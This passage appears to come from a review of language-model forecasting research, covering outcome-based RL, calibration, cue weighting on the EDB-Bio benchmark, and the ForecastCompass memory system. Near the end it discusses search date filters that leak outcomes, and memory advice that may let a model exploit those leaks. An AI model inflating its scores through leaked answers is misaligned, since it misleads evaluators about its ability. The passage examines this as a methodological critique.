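The comparisons with larger models need even more caution. Afifi and colleagues report that their model scored better than every frontier model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the two models' squared errors on a question typically differ by 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.012, six times the reported gap. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than either model. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the trained model scored 0.274 and its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 grew to 0.007, but both models were further behind a constant 50%.

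Polymarket's prices scored 0.189 on the full set. When Afifi and colleagues let the models see the price, all of their forecasts moved towards it and none reliably beat it. Seeing the price improved the scores of the two Qwen versions by about 0.04 and those of the frontier models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times any effect of training. Any study that leaves market odds in the evidence therefore risks measuring how well a model copies them. Neither Mantic nor the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues mentions removing odds from the news given to the models. Levy checked for them and found the current price or a figure close to it in 8 of 1,024 summaries, too few to explain the results.

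Turtel and colleagues' best 2025 model scored 0.190, beating the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. The market did better than both, at 0.151. Xu and colleagues think the result suggests, but does not establish, that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model. In a trading simulation, the trained model made $52 on bets costing $433, almost entirely on questions with market prices between 40% and 60%. It had no significant advantage where the market was confident. Every model in the simulation, including the untrained one, made a profit, so the profit is weak evidence of what training added.

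Mantic's trained model scored only marginally higher than Gemini 3 Pro, but it was unusually useful in combination with other models. In the best ensemble of five forecasts, two came from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Only Grok 4 was harder to replace. A model gets that much weight only if it is accurate and makes different errors from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, and combining them helped little. The 40% weight probably somewhat overstates the trained model's value, since Mantic seems to have chosen and evaluated the combination on the same tournament questions. More seriously, the training questions ran until December 2025, months after the tournament, so the research for later questions could have taught the model how some of the test events turned out.

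Many of these researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. Lightning Rod Labs, where Turtel works, has a proprietary system for generating training questions. Mantic builds forecasting systems. Thinking Machines published Mantic's results and provides the training service Mantic used. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments that others can repeat. The *Future-as-Label* team released its data and model, as did Chandak and colleagues, whose main affiliations are academic. Xu and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested OpenForecaster with real money or in tournaments against experts.

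### Whether outcomes alone improve calibration

The 2025 experiment cannot settle this question on its own, because its large-scale runs also penalized gibberish and could reward the quality of the explanation. The two 2026 studies by Turtel and colleagues provide clearer evidence because their rewards depended only on the stated probability and the outcome, apart from a penalty for unusable answers in the five-reward comparison. In *Future-as-Label*, ECE fell by about half on Metaculus and by nearly two thirds on the generated questions. In the five-reward comparison, ECE was 0.110 before training and between 0.031 and 0.073 at the end of all six repeated runs.

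Outcome feedback alone therefore improves calibration in language models, at least when the model starts out poorly calibrated, the algorithm doesn't distort the proper reward, and later questions resemble those in training. The models improved even though each question gave them only one outcome and nobody told them that they were overconfident or which way to adjust.

But recalibrating the untrained model's probabilities on the same resolved questions might have achieved the same with much less compute. None of these studies reports a comparison between the trained model and an untrained one recalibrated this way. In the five-reward comparison, the median of five forecasts from the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.179. Subtracting the squared ECE, a rough stand-in for perfect recalibration, lowers that to about 0.167, close to the 0.165 for a single forecast from the trained models.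 Taking the median of five forecasts from the trained models and applying the same correction gives about 0.157 with the Brier reward and 0.161 with the logarithmic one. The remaining advantage of 0.007 to 0.010 is the part of the gain that could reflect a better reading of the evidence.

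## Whether outcome training teaches models to weight evidence

To test whether training on outcomes has taught a model to weight evidence, researchers need to know exactly what evidence the model had and to add that evidence piece by piece. Questions about the news rarely allow this. Igoe and colleagues built a benchmark from published biology experiments that does, and trained a model on it using only outcomes. Training made the model respond more proportionately to evidence. It also made the model better at telling true hypotheses from false ones, but only with the kinds of evidence it had trained on.

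### Experiments as resolved questions

Each question in the benchmark, EDB-Bio, concerns a hypothesis that a real experiment has already tested. The forecaster sees up to 16 results from other experiments and states the probability that that experiment's hidden result supports the hypothesis. One question is whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. In the results shown to the forecaster, the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in skin cells. A different drug showed no clear effect in the target cells, and three other results were irrelevant. The hidden result supported the hypothesis.

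The questions cover three fields: how drugs change gene activity, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each field has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, and half of the hypotheses in each are true. Every result has a label stating how it relates to the hypothesis, such as the same drug in a different cell line. The model gets no information about how informative results of that kind are.

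Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they call Ibis0. The direct version states a probability immediately, and the reasoning version writes out its reasoning first. They trained both by RL with a Brier reward, leaving out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which distorts training. The third version is a classifier trained with a logarithmic loss, and it outputs a single number instead of text.

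| Model | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.70 |
| Ibis0, direct | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.75 |

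For the direct version, training lowered the reliability term by 0.108 and raised resolution by 0.033, so about three quarters of the improvement came from better calibration. That share was nearly nine tenths for the reasoning version and about two thirds for the classifier.

Igoe and colleagues also compared a trained model with a recalibrated untrained one, which the news studies did not do. They fitted the two constants of the log-odds recalibration on half of the test questions in each field and applied them to the other half. This lowered the untrained model's Brier score to 0.232 for direct answers and 0.215 with reasoning. The trained versions, recalibrated in the same way, scored 0.192 and 0.206. Training therefore improved the Brier score beyond recalibration by 0.040 for direct answers but only 0.009 with reasoning, about the same as the 0.007 to 0.010 that remained in the five-reward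 comparison. Claude Opus 5, which was not trained on these questions, scored 0.200 after recalibration.

Written reasoning may already extract much of the available information from the evidence, leaving less for training to add. The reasoning version also trained on fewer questions, roughly 10,000 compared with 17,000 for the direct version, judging by the number of training steps and forecasts per step.

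Unlike recalibration, telling the models to assume that half the hypotheses were true requires no resolved questions, but it improved calibration only modestly and made discrimination worse.

### Learning facts instead of weights

A model's discrimination can improve because it has learned facts about the hypotheses themselves, even if it uses evidence no better. On the genetic questions, the classifier gave the true answer an average probability of 73% before it had seen any evidence, and 16 results added only 5 percentage points. On the questions about cancer cells, it started near 50% and gained 18 points. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability in genetics to variants that people tend to inherit together, because a finding about one variant reveals a lot about its neighbors. More than half of the hidden genetic results had also appeared as evidence in other questions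 during training or validation. Excluding these questions barely changed the average scores across the three fields.

Much of the learning on the drug questions may have been statistical. A decision-tree model given only numbers, with no names of drugs, genes or cell lines, scored 0.221. The direct version of Ibis0 scored 0.215 and the classifier 0.206. Reading effect sizes and significance levels correctly is a form of weighting evidence, but it requires little knowledge of biology.

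### The size of each update

The weight of evidence is the change in log-odds that a result produces, and researchers can use it to check each of a model's updates separately. If the updates are the right size, then when a result doubles the model's odds on a hypothesis, the real odds that the hypothesis is true should also double. Igoe and colleagues sort the updates into five groups by size. Among forecasts that started from similar probabilities, they then compare how often hypotheses were true in each group with how often hypotheses were true after updates close to zero. This comparison gives the slope β, the change in the real log-odds per unit of change in the model's log-odds. The slope is 1 if the updates are the right size, below 1 if the model overreacts and above 1 if it underreacts.

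The untrained Qwen3 had a β of only 0.13 without reasoning. If it moves a forecast from 50% to 80%, it multiplies the odds by 4, or adds 6 decibans, but on average the outcomes justify only 0.13 × 6 ≈ 0.8 decibans, or a move to about 55%. The direct version of Ibis0 reached a β of 0.89, so for the same move the outcomes would justify going to 77%. It was the only model whose confidence interval included 1. The frontier models fell between these values. The classifier had the best Brier score, but its β was only 0.41, so the outcomes would justify going only to 64%.

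The models that answer in text gave one randomly sampled answer at each step. This randomness pushes β towards zero, so the untrained model's overreaction is partly noise, but it cannot explain the classifier's low β because the classifier's output involves no sampling. The analysis also leaves out updates where the stated probability did not change, which were 68% of updates for the direct version of Ibis0. Its β of 0.89 therefore describes only the other 32%, and the model could still be failing to update on some results that should have changed its forecast.

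β reflects the scale b in the log-odds formula for the bill forecaster, not the ratios between the cue weights, so shrinking all the log-odds by the same factor could in principle have raised it from 0.13 to 0.89.

The classifier's final forecasts were fairly well calibrated, but its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been. Both can be true if the changes between forecasts are partly noise, for example because an extra irrelevant result alters how the classifier processes all the others. Shrinking all its log-odds enough to correct the updates would probably make the final forecasts underconfident.

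Two further tests suggest that the classifier reads evidence inconsistently. In one, Igoe and colleagues paired a result supporting a hypothesis with a constructed mirror image that refuted it equally strongly. The pair's effect on the log-odds should equal the sum of the separate effects. The untrained model was off by 7.5 decibans when answering directly, and the classifier by 4.2, but the direct version of Ibis0 was off by only 0.9. GPT-5.6-Sol was off by 0.3 without any training on the task. In the other test, they moved one compelling result to different places in the sequence. The classifier gave it 1.0 deciban more weight when it came first, the largest such effect of any model.

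### Which results carry the most weight

Igoe and colleagues tested whether models update more on more relevant evidence. They had PhD-level bioinformaticians rank the kinds of evidence in each field by relevance. For the drug questions, the bioinformaticians ranked results for the same drug in another cell line first, then drugs with the same mechanism, other drugs in the same cell line, a summary of the drug's effects across the whole genome, and finally unrelated results. Igoe and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between a result's relevance and the size of the update it caused.

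| Field | Ibis0, direct | Ibis0, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The untrained model's correlation on the drug questions was 0.07 without reasoning. Outcome training therefore moved the direct version's ranking closer to the experts', at least in this field, although relevance was not part of the reward. This is better evidence of learned cue weights than β is, because shrinking all updates equally would leave the rank correlation unchanged. The correlations are low, but even an ideal forecaster's might be well below 1, because 88% of the results in the drug questions are statistically inconclusive and may deserve little weight however relevant their subjects are.

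After training, the direct version of Ibis0 no longer put too much weight on genome-wide summaries, one of the drug cues mentioned earlier, but it still neglected drugs with the same mechanism. In genetics, the experts considered links between the same gene and the same trait more relevant, but all the models gave more weight to a variant's links with other traits.

The models may be right in these cases. Igoe and colleagues say that the experts' ranking may be at fault, and one of their examples supports this for the drugs. The benchmark labels the malaria drug artesunate as having the same mechanism as belumosudil, but the two match only in the broad category "inhibitor/antagonist", and the benchmark lists different specific targets for them. If many of the matches are this loose, a forecaster should discount them.

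Igoe and colleagues also tested whether a model that can weight results can choose the most informative experiment. The direct version of Ibis0 did no better at this than the other models they asked. They did better by using the classifier's forecasts to compute how much each experiment was likely to reduce the classifier's uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, against at most 0.062 for any model they asked. But they measured the information gained with the same classifier, which favors this method. The method was only slightly ahead of asking Claude Opus 5 when judged by the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer.

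### Calibration transferred and discrimination did not

Igoe and colleagues also trained classifiers on two of the fields and tested them on the third. The last two columns show how much of the improvement from training on all three fields remained.

| Field left out | Brier, untrained | Brier, other two fields | Brier, all three | Reliability gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
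| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

In a new field, the classifier kept most of its gain in calibration but essentially none of its gain in resolution. It still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% in two of the three fields. Anything it had learned about weighting evidence was specific to the kinds of evidence it had trained on.

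Even the transfer of calibration may only reflect a shared base rate, as Igoe and colleagues note. Half of the hypotheses in each field are true, so a model that had learned only that proportion would be better calibrated in all three. Testing the model on a field with a different proportion would settle the question, and such fields are easy to find. In the data behind the benchmark, only about 9% of drug measurements are significant, and cancer cells depend on the gene in about 10% of gene and cell-line pairs.

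These figures also make the untrained models' low probabilities look more reasonable. Expecting most such hypotheses to fail is correct for biology in general, but not for this benchmark. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was above 0.3 in both of these fields but only 0.08 in genetics, where the source catalog consists mostly of positive findings. Training therefore probably corrected, in part, a reasonable prior that did not fit the way the questions were selected.

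### Finding evidence and interpreting it

EDB-Bio supplies the evidence, but most forecasters have to find it. In AlphaBet, the search agent that Ye and colleagues trained on news questions, outcome training can improve both the search and the forecast that follows. They separate the two mathematically. Let q be the probability that the whole dated news archive supports, q_H the probability that the agent's own findings support, and p the probability it states. With a Brier reward, the agent's expected loss on a yes/no question, compared with an ideal forecaster that uses the whole archive, is the average of

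(q − q_H)² + (q_H − p)².

The first term is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. Suppose an agent's findings support 60%, because the full archive would support 80% in half of such cases and 40% in the other half. The missing evidence adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average loss. If the agent forecasts 70% instead of 60%, that adds another 0.1² = 0.01.

Ye and colleagues trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air and tested it on two sets of questions from March to May 2026. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

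| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo, accuracy | Forecast-Dojo, Brier | FutureX, accuracy | FutureX, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| Before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| After training | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

Training on several forecast dates per event worked better than training on one. Accuracy on Forecast-Dojo rose by nine points. Making every forecast less extreme could not have produced this gain, because it does not change which outcome the model considers most likely. The trained model must therefore have often favored a different outcome than it did before training. A learned bias, such as a preference for "no", could explain some of the gain, but a gain this large more plausibly comes from having better evidence or interpreting it better.

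To tell whether training improved search or the use of evidence, Ye and colleagues varied which model gathered the evidence and which model forecast from it. If the same reader forecasts better from evidence that the trained model found, search has improved. If the trained model forecasts better than the untrained one from the same evidence, it has become better at reading the evidence or reporting a probability. They found both improvements. But the second comparison covers every step between the evidence and the stated probability, so part of the improvement could come from the model becoming less overconfident in general. Better forecasts from the same evidence are therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that the model learned to weight cues better.

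### Cue weights in judgments about texts

Laubrock applied the lens model equation directly to language models judging whether German texts were written by humans or AI. The models judged texts they were given rather than forecasting events, and chance plays no part in the correct answer. The results still show how labels can affect a model's cue weights when noise is not the obstacle.

Laubrock measured 34 properties, such as word length, sentence structure and readability, in 300 short chat messages. Together, these properties predicted authorship (human or AI) with a correlation R_e of 0.56. The matching index G should be close to 1 for a judge that uses these cues properly, but it was between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the models after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. These four models used the cues backwards, tending to treat long words, adjectives,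 nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, although the human messages in this collection had more long words and adjectives. One of the four, Qwen3, already used the cues backwards before post-training. Another model, OLMo 2, had a G of 0.37 after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of its post-training.

The models also misweighted cues when they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. After post-training, all the models in this analysis treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail barely correlated with whether a review was genuine (r = 0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the single cue with the strongest correlation (r = −0.33).

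A stated base rate is also a cue, and its correct weight is known under simple assumptions. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The odds differ by a factor of 16 between these statements, so an ideal judge would shift its log-odds by 12 decibans for every text. Before post-training, the models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The wording also mattered, as one model's shift fell by about half when the sentence gave the share of human texts first. The post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general, so their overreaction to the base rate is partly a matter of scale, like a β below 1.

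To test whether labels could change how a model weights evidence, Laubrock then trained OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of news articles, labelled correctly in one condition and randomly in the other. The table gives the results as AUROC, calculated from the paper's d′ scores.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other news from the same source | 1.00 | 0.54 |
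| Local newspaper articles | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Chat messages | 0.34 | 0.44 |

About 2,000 labels were enough to train the model to judge news excellently and textbook summaries well, but the same labels made it worse than chance on the chat messages. The cues that indicate AI authorship in news apparently indicate human authorship in chats. A probe that Laubrock trained on the base model's internal states for news also ranked the chats in the wrong order. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but only at 0.04 with the answers of models trained on random labels.

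The model therefore learned cue weights from the labels and kept applying them where they were no longer valid. This is worse than the result in EDB-Bio, where the transferred classifiers mostly gained no resolution. A comparable forecaster would learn from one country's elections that early polls underestimate the incumbent, then make the same adjustment where polls overestimate the incumbent.

The probes for the texts barely changed during this training. The model already represented the difference between human and AI-written texts, and the labels mainly changed how it used this information to answer. That may be why 2,000 examples were enough. Examples in the prompt also helped somewhat, without any training. Sixteen labeled messages reliably improved judgments of the chats in 8 of the 11 cases Laubrock tested, while two examples hardly helped.

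### Rewarding the rate instead of the result

Most real outcomes are noisier than these labels. In the football experiment described earlier, Singh, Reddy and Chopra reduced the noise by rewarding their model with past win rates from similar situations instead of single results. If teams in a given situation won 70% of the time, a forecast of 80% scores worse than one of 70%, whether or not the team won. A single result with a 70% chance has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.046 for a rate from 100 comparable games, so detecting the same error would take about a hundredth as many questions.

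Training with this reward is close to training on cue validity. Task information describes how cues relate to outcomes, and the win rate in a given situation is one such relation. The model gets a single target for the whole combination of cues rather than a separate weight for each, but the weights are easy to recover. If two situations differ only in the score, the difference between their win rates is the effect of the score. A model trained on single results has to learn this difference by averaging over many games.

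With this reward, the model matched the betting market's calibration, but good calibration alone does not show that it weights every cue correctly.

The method also depends on how the researchers define similar situations. If the definition leaves out injuries, the model earns the highest reward by ignoring them in its forecast, even if they matter and the model knows about them. The result of a single game is noisy, but it reflects every factor that affected the game, including those that nobody thought to record.

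### Whether models escape the failure seen in people

Outcome feedback seems to harm people mainly by making them less consistent, because they adjust their judgments after each surprise. RL makes only small changes after each batch of questions. In EDB-Bio, it made the direct version of Ibis0 far more consistent at combining conflicting results than the model it started from, and brought it closer to the experts' ranking of the evidence on the drug questions. Models can therefore learn something about cue weights from outcomes alone without becoming less consistent.

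But they did so under favorable conditions. The evidence came in a standard format with its relation to the hypothesis labeled, and the same kinds of evidence recurred throughout training. Every drug question included at least one result for the same drug in another cell line, so every outcome was relevant to how much weight that kind of evidence should get. The gain in discrimination appeared only when the test questions used the same kinds of evidence as the training questions.

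The models also had far more feedback than people did. The direct version of Ibis0 learned from about 17,000 outcomes, while participants in Peterson, Hammond and Summers's experiment gave three cues distinct weights in the right order after 40. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but these results give no evidence that models need fewer outcomes than people to learn cue weights. Models' advantage is that they can learn from many more outcomes than a person could remember or would have the patience to study.

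Cues recur much less often in news questions. If a cue is relevant to only one question in fifty, it takes about 17,000 questions to collect the roughly 340 relevant outcomes needed to detect a ten-point error. Ibis0's direct version was trained on that many questions in total.

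## Written feedback about which factors predict the outcome

A developer can also give a model written information about cues without changing its parameters. For example, the developer could state in the prompt how often past bills passed with and without the committee chair's support. This would be task information, which improved people's judgments in Balzer and colleagues' experiments.

In systems built for news questions, the model writes this feedback itself after looking at resolved questions. The most detailed example, ForecastCompass, produced clearly better forecasts than the same model without a memory, though some of its results are hard to explain. General advice on how to reason, such as starting from a base rate, has helped little.

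### How ForecastCompass learns from resolved questions

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du et al., 2026) describes a system that sorts questions by type and keeps a written memory for each type. The model assigns every question to a subcategory, such as the winner of a team sports match or whether a commodity will reach a certain price by a certain date. If no subcategory fits, the model proposes a new one, and a further step merges overlapping proposals. On FutureX, a benchmark that releases new forecasting questions every week, the system had 37 subcategories after week 5 and 53 after week 10.

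The memory for each subcategory has two parts. The factor memory lists what tends to predict the outcome, along with things to check, common mistakes and the usual effect on the probability. For example, one entry for commodity prices is that falling inventories make prices more likely to reach higher thresholds. The calibration memory lists principles for turning evidence into probabilities, such as staying close to an official price published the same day, or not counting correlated signals as independent evidence.

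The model first lists up to five factors to investigate, drawing suggestions from the factor memory. It then searches for evidence on those factors and gives its probabilities, using the calibration memory as a checklist. It can search only information from at least a week before the question resolves.

After the question resolves, the model works through it again without the date restriction. It compares the two attempts with each other and with the actual outcome, then suggests changes to the memory. The model might have missed a factor, relied too much on a misleading signal or been too confident. A second step keeps only the lessons that appear in at least two questions. A third rewrites the memory, keeping existing factors unless repeated evidence counts against them. The system does all this twice for each week of FutureX questions.

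Requiring two questions filters out some noise, but it is a weak test. Two independent events that each have a true probability of 30% both happen 9% of the time, so two surprises with a common feature can easily be a coincidence. By the earlier estimate, detecting a ten-point error takes about 340 questions.

### What each memory contributed

Chang and colleagues tested the two memories separately with GPT-5-mini on four weeks of FutureX questions. Their Brier score runs from 0 to 2, like Ye and colleagues'. Their ECE compares the model's confidence in the answer it rated most likely with how often that answer was right.

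| Version | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.241 | 0.263 |
| Calibration memory only | 0.207 | 0.209 |
| Factor memory only | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| Both memories | 0.187 | 0.195 |

Every version, including the one without a memory, began by listing factors, so the improvement came from the contents of the memories and not from the instruction to think about factors.

The factor memory and the calibration memory each improved both the Brier score and ECE by similar amounts. The factor memory did slightly better on the Brier score and slightly worse on ECE. One might expect this pattern if the factor memory improved discrimination and the calibration memory improved calibration, but the differences of 0.002 and 0.011 are too small to mean much. The two memories also overlap, because the factor entries include advice on how far to move the probability.

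A written memory can improve the forecasts of a model that didn't write it. When Chang and colleagues swapped memories between GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, forecasts were still better than those made without a memory.

### Simpler memories of the same outcomes

Reflexion, a method from 2023, has a model write a short reflection after each attempt at a task and shows it relevant reflections before later attempts. In Chang and colleagues' adaptation to forecasting, the reflections discuss which factors the model missed or overrated, given the outcome. This gives the model feedback on individual factors, but the method does not combine the reflections into a memory for each type of question. A-Mem, another method they tested, stores past forecasts with their outcomes and retrieves similar ones.

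The table gives average Brier scores for GPT-5-mini, including results on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of prediction-market questions.

| Memory | FutureX | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.241 | 0.150 |
| Reflexion | 0.203 | 0.150 |
| Reflexion, plus attempts made after the outcome | 0.198 | 0.138 |
| A-Mem | 0.194 | 0.109 |
| ForecastCompass, without weekly updates | 0.203 | 0.083 |
| ForecastCompass | 0.187 | 0.075 |
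| None, but with unrestricted search after the outcome | 0.197 | 0.109 |

On FutureX, Reflexion achieved about 70% of ForecastCompass's improvement, and about 80% when it could also reflect on the attempts made after the outcome. Most of the benefit in that case seems to come from having some record of past outcomes, whatever its structure. The structure mattered more with Gemini-2.5-Flash, where ForecastCompass lowered the FutureX score from 0.266 to 0.216, Reflexion lowered it only to 0.252, and A-Mem did not help.

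The version without weekly updates, which kept the memory built from a single initial week, achieved nearly nine tenths of the full system's improvement on Prophet Arena. One week of outcomes is very little evidence of how strongly each factor predicts results, so much of the memory may repeat what the model had already learned in training, such as the importance of injuries in sport. Writing these factors down could still help by making the model check them every time. A useful comparison would be a memory that the model writes from the name of the subcategory, without seeing any outcomes.

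### How solid the improvement is

The FutureX averages include week 1, which Chang and colleagues used to choose how many times the system revises its memory. Over the other three weeks, the average Brier score was 0.175 for ForecastCompass, 0.179 for A-Mem, 0.189 for Reflexion and 0.218 without a memory. ForecastCompass still did better than forecasting without a memory, but its lead over A-Mem nearly disappeared.

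The weekly samples are also small. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) reports that FutureX released 80 questions for one week in September 2026. With 80 questions in ten equally filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.12. Averaging ECE over several weeks does not remove this error, because ECE is never negative. A substantial part of every ECE in the tables may therefore be noise.

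Chang and colleagues report a Brier score improvement of 0.026 over no memory on FutureX, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.044. They give a p-value below 0.001, but an interval that ends so close to zero suggests a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. Reflexion improved the score by 0.019 in the same analysis, and they did not test the difference between the two methods directly.

Another six weeks of FutureX questions provide better evidence. ForecastCompass averaged 0.196, compared with 0.220 for Reflexion and 0.227 without a memory, and it beat both every week. If ForecastCompass and Reflexion were equally good, one of them would win all six weeks about one time in 32. ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.161.

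However, the benefit depends on how many times the system revises its memory. In the first of these weeks, the model scored 0.225 without a memory and improved to 0.209 with the chosen two rounds of revision, but it did worse than without a memory when it used one round (0.240) or three (0.232).

### The Prophet Arena result

On Prophet Arena, ForecastCompass halved the Brier score. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.056 to 0.092, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the result is surprisingly good. To match ForecastCompass's score of 0.075 on two-outcome questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster that was equally sure of every answer would have to be about 96% sure. ForecastCompass also did better than the same model without a memory when that model could search for the answer after the event.

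Chang and colleagues explain that the model with unrestricted search is not an upper limit, because hindsight can make it overconfident. That is possible, but a forecaster that finds the result should score close to zero, so the model's score of 0.109 suggests that it often failed to find or use the answer. ForecastCompass also learns from these attempts, although its revision step also sees the true outcome.

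Another possibility is that later information got through the date filter. Tao and colleagues tested such filters by rerunning searches for 60 settled questions and asking only for pages published before the forecast date. Depending on the search provider, the filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. With the leakiest results, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.224 when it used results recorded before the events.

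A leaked result would also help a model without a memory, but the memory may help the model make more use of it. The sports memory has an entry for deciding whether a forecast "should collapse toward a recorded outcome", and a warning against staying uncertain after reliable confirmation. This advice could have come from the attempts with unrestricted search, and the memory also has a rule against using evidence from after the cutoff date. But a real forecast is made a week before the result, when there should be no recorded outcome to find. The published results do not show whether leaks contributed to the score.

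The memory could also have led to a real improvement by directing the model to betting odds, since the first factor listed for sports matches is the market's expectation. The model would then be using a better cue, but it would not have learned much about injuries or home advantage.

### Inferred factors and measured validities

In the experiments on people, the experimenter knew how strongly each cue predicted the outcome, but in ForecastCompass, the model that made the forecasting errors also generates the explanations for them. If it gives press coverage too much weight, it can attribute a failed forecast to a misreading of the coverage, and the next version of the memory will still list press coverage as an important factor.

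The factor memory also doesn't give the strength of each factor in numbers. The prompt for revising it excludes raw metrics and thresholds, and the factors should remain meaningful without numerical rules. The entries mostly give a direction and a rough size, such as a "moderate" adjustment for travel. Castellan's students, by contrast, got a number for each cue but no direction. Direction seems to be what helps people, so the factor memory may contain the more useful part of task information. But two factors that both raise the probability can deserve very different weights.

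Chang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the memories on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, and ForecastCompass's memories got the highest average rating. These ratings show that the advice seems sensible to another language model. To test whether a factor is valid, researchers would have to code it for many resolved questions and measure how well it predicts the outcomes.

Feedback that gives a model correct factors could improve its forecasts without changing any cue weights. The model uses its list of factors as a search plan, so a better list can lead it to evidence it would otherwise miss. In lens-model terms, this raises R_e, the predictability of the outcome from the available cues, and leaves G unchanged. Missing evidence seems to be a large part of the problem for current forecasters. Where models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times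 as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to information they had misread. Researchers could separate the effect of better search from that of better weighting by giving a model the same fixed evidence with and without the factor memory.

### Instructions to think about base rates

Prompts that tell a model how to reason don't include information about which factors predict the outcome. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 such prompts with a plain request for a probability. The four models, all from 2024, received no news and answered 100 yes/no questions that resolved in December 2024. Negative changes in the Brier score, here on the ordinary scale, are improvements.

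| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 13.4 points |
| Estimate how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Start with a prior and update it (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
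| Propose several answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant in the main analysis, which accounts for differences between questions and models. A simpler analysis found significant improvements from both base-rate prompts, but it treated nearly 400 forecasts on the same 100 questions as independent. In a second experiment, which added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, combining the two base-rate prompts improved the score by only 0.004, and combining a base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning had no effect.

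The Bayesian prompt may have made forecasts worse partly by making them more extreme, since extreme forecasts need better evidence. This cannot be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme without making them worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing it. In a second experiment, a prompt written by experienced human forecasters also made forecasts worse. The prompt asked for odds conditional on two or three related statements, and it raised the Brier score by 0.023.

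These experiments tested instructions to consider base rates, which differ from task information. The instructions didn't supply the base rate, so the model had to recall or invent it. The closest parallel in the experiments with people is Brehmer and Kuylenstierna's, where instructions to use a statistical strategy did not help either. The models are also old, and newer ones may consider base rates without being asked. The results are therefore weak evidence against giving a model actual frequencies.

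### Human forecasts as anchors

A developer can also show the model human forecasts. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, added the current average forecast on the platform Metaculus to the prompts of three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often the models changed their forecasts in the same direction as the human average after a news report.

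This agreement rose from 25% to 28% for the smallest model, but fell from 35% to 31% and from 34% to 31% for the other two. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models could not use even a strong external signal. But the measure is rather crude. The models gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not follow a move in the human average from 60% to 63%, which still counted as a change. The experiment also did not test whether the human forecast brought the models' probabilities closer to the outcomes.

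Larger models do benefit from anchors. In Afifi and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, market prices improved every model's score. Tao and colleagues showed market prices to Gemini 3.8 Flash in a trading simulation, and its Brier score improved by 0.018. The model still scored 0.010 worse than the prices because its forecasts moved only about halfway toward them.

On the questions Tao and colleagues used, it seems best to put nearly all the weight on the market price when combining it with model forecasts. When they gave the price and the average forecast of four models equal weight, the Brier score was 0.205 (lower is better). With 80% of the weight on the price it was 0.200, and the price alone scored 0.199.

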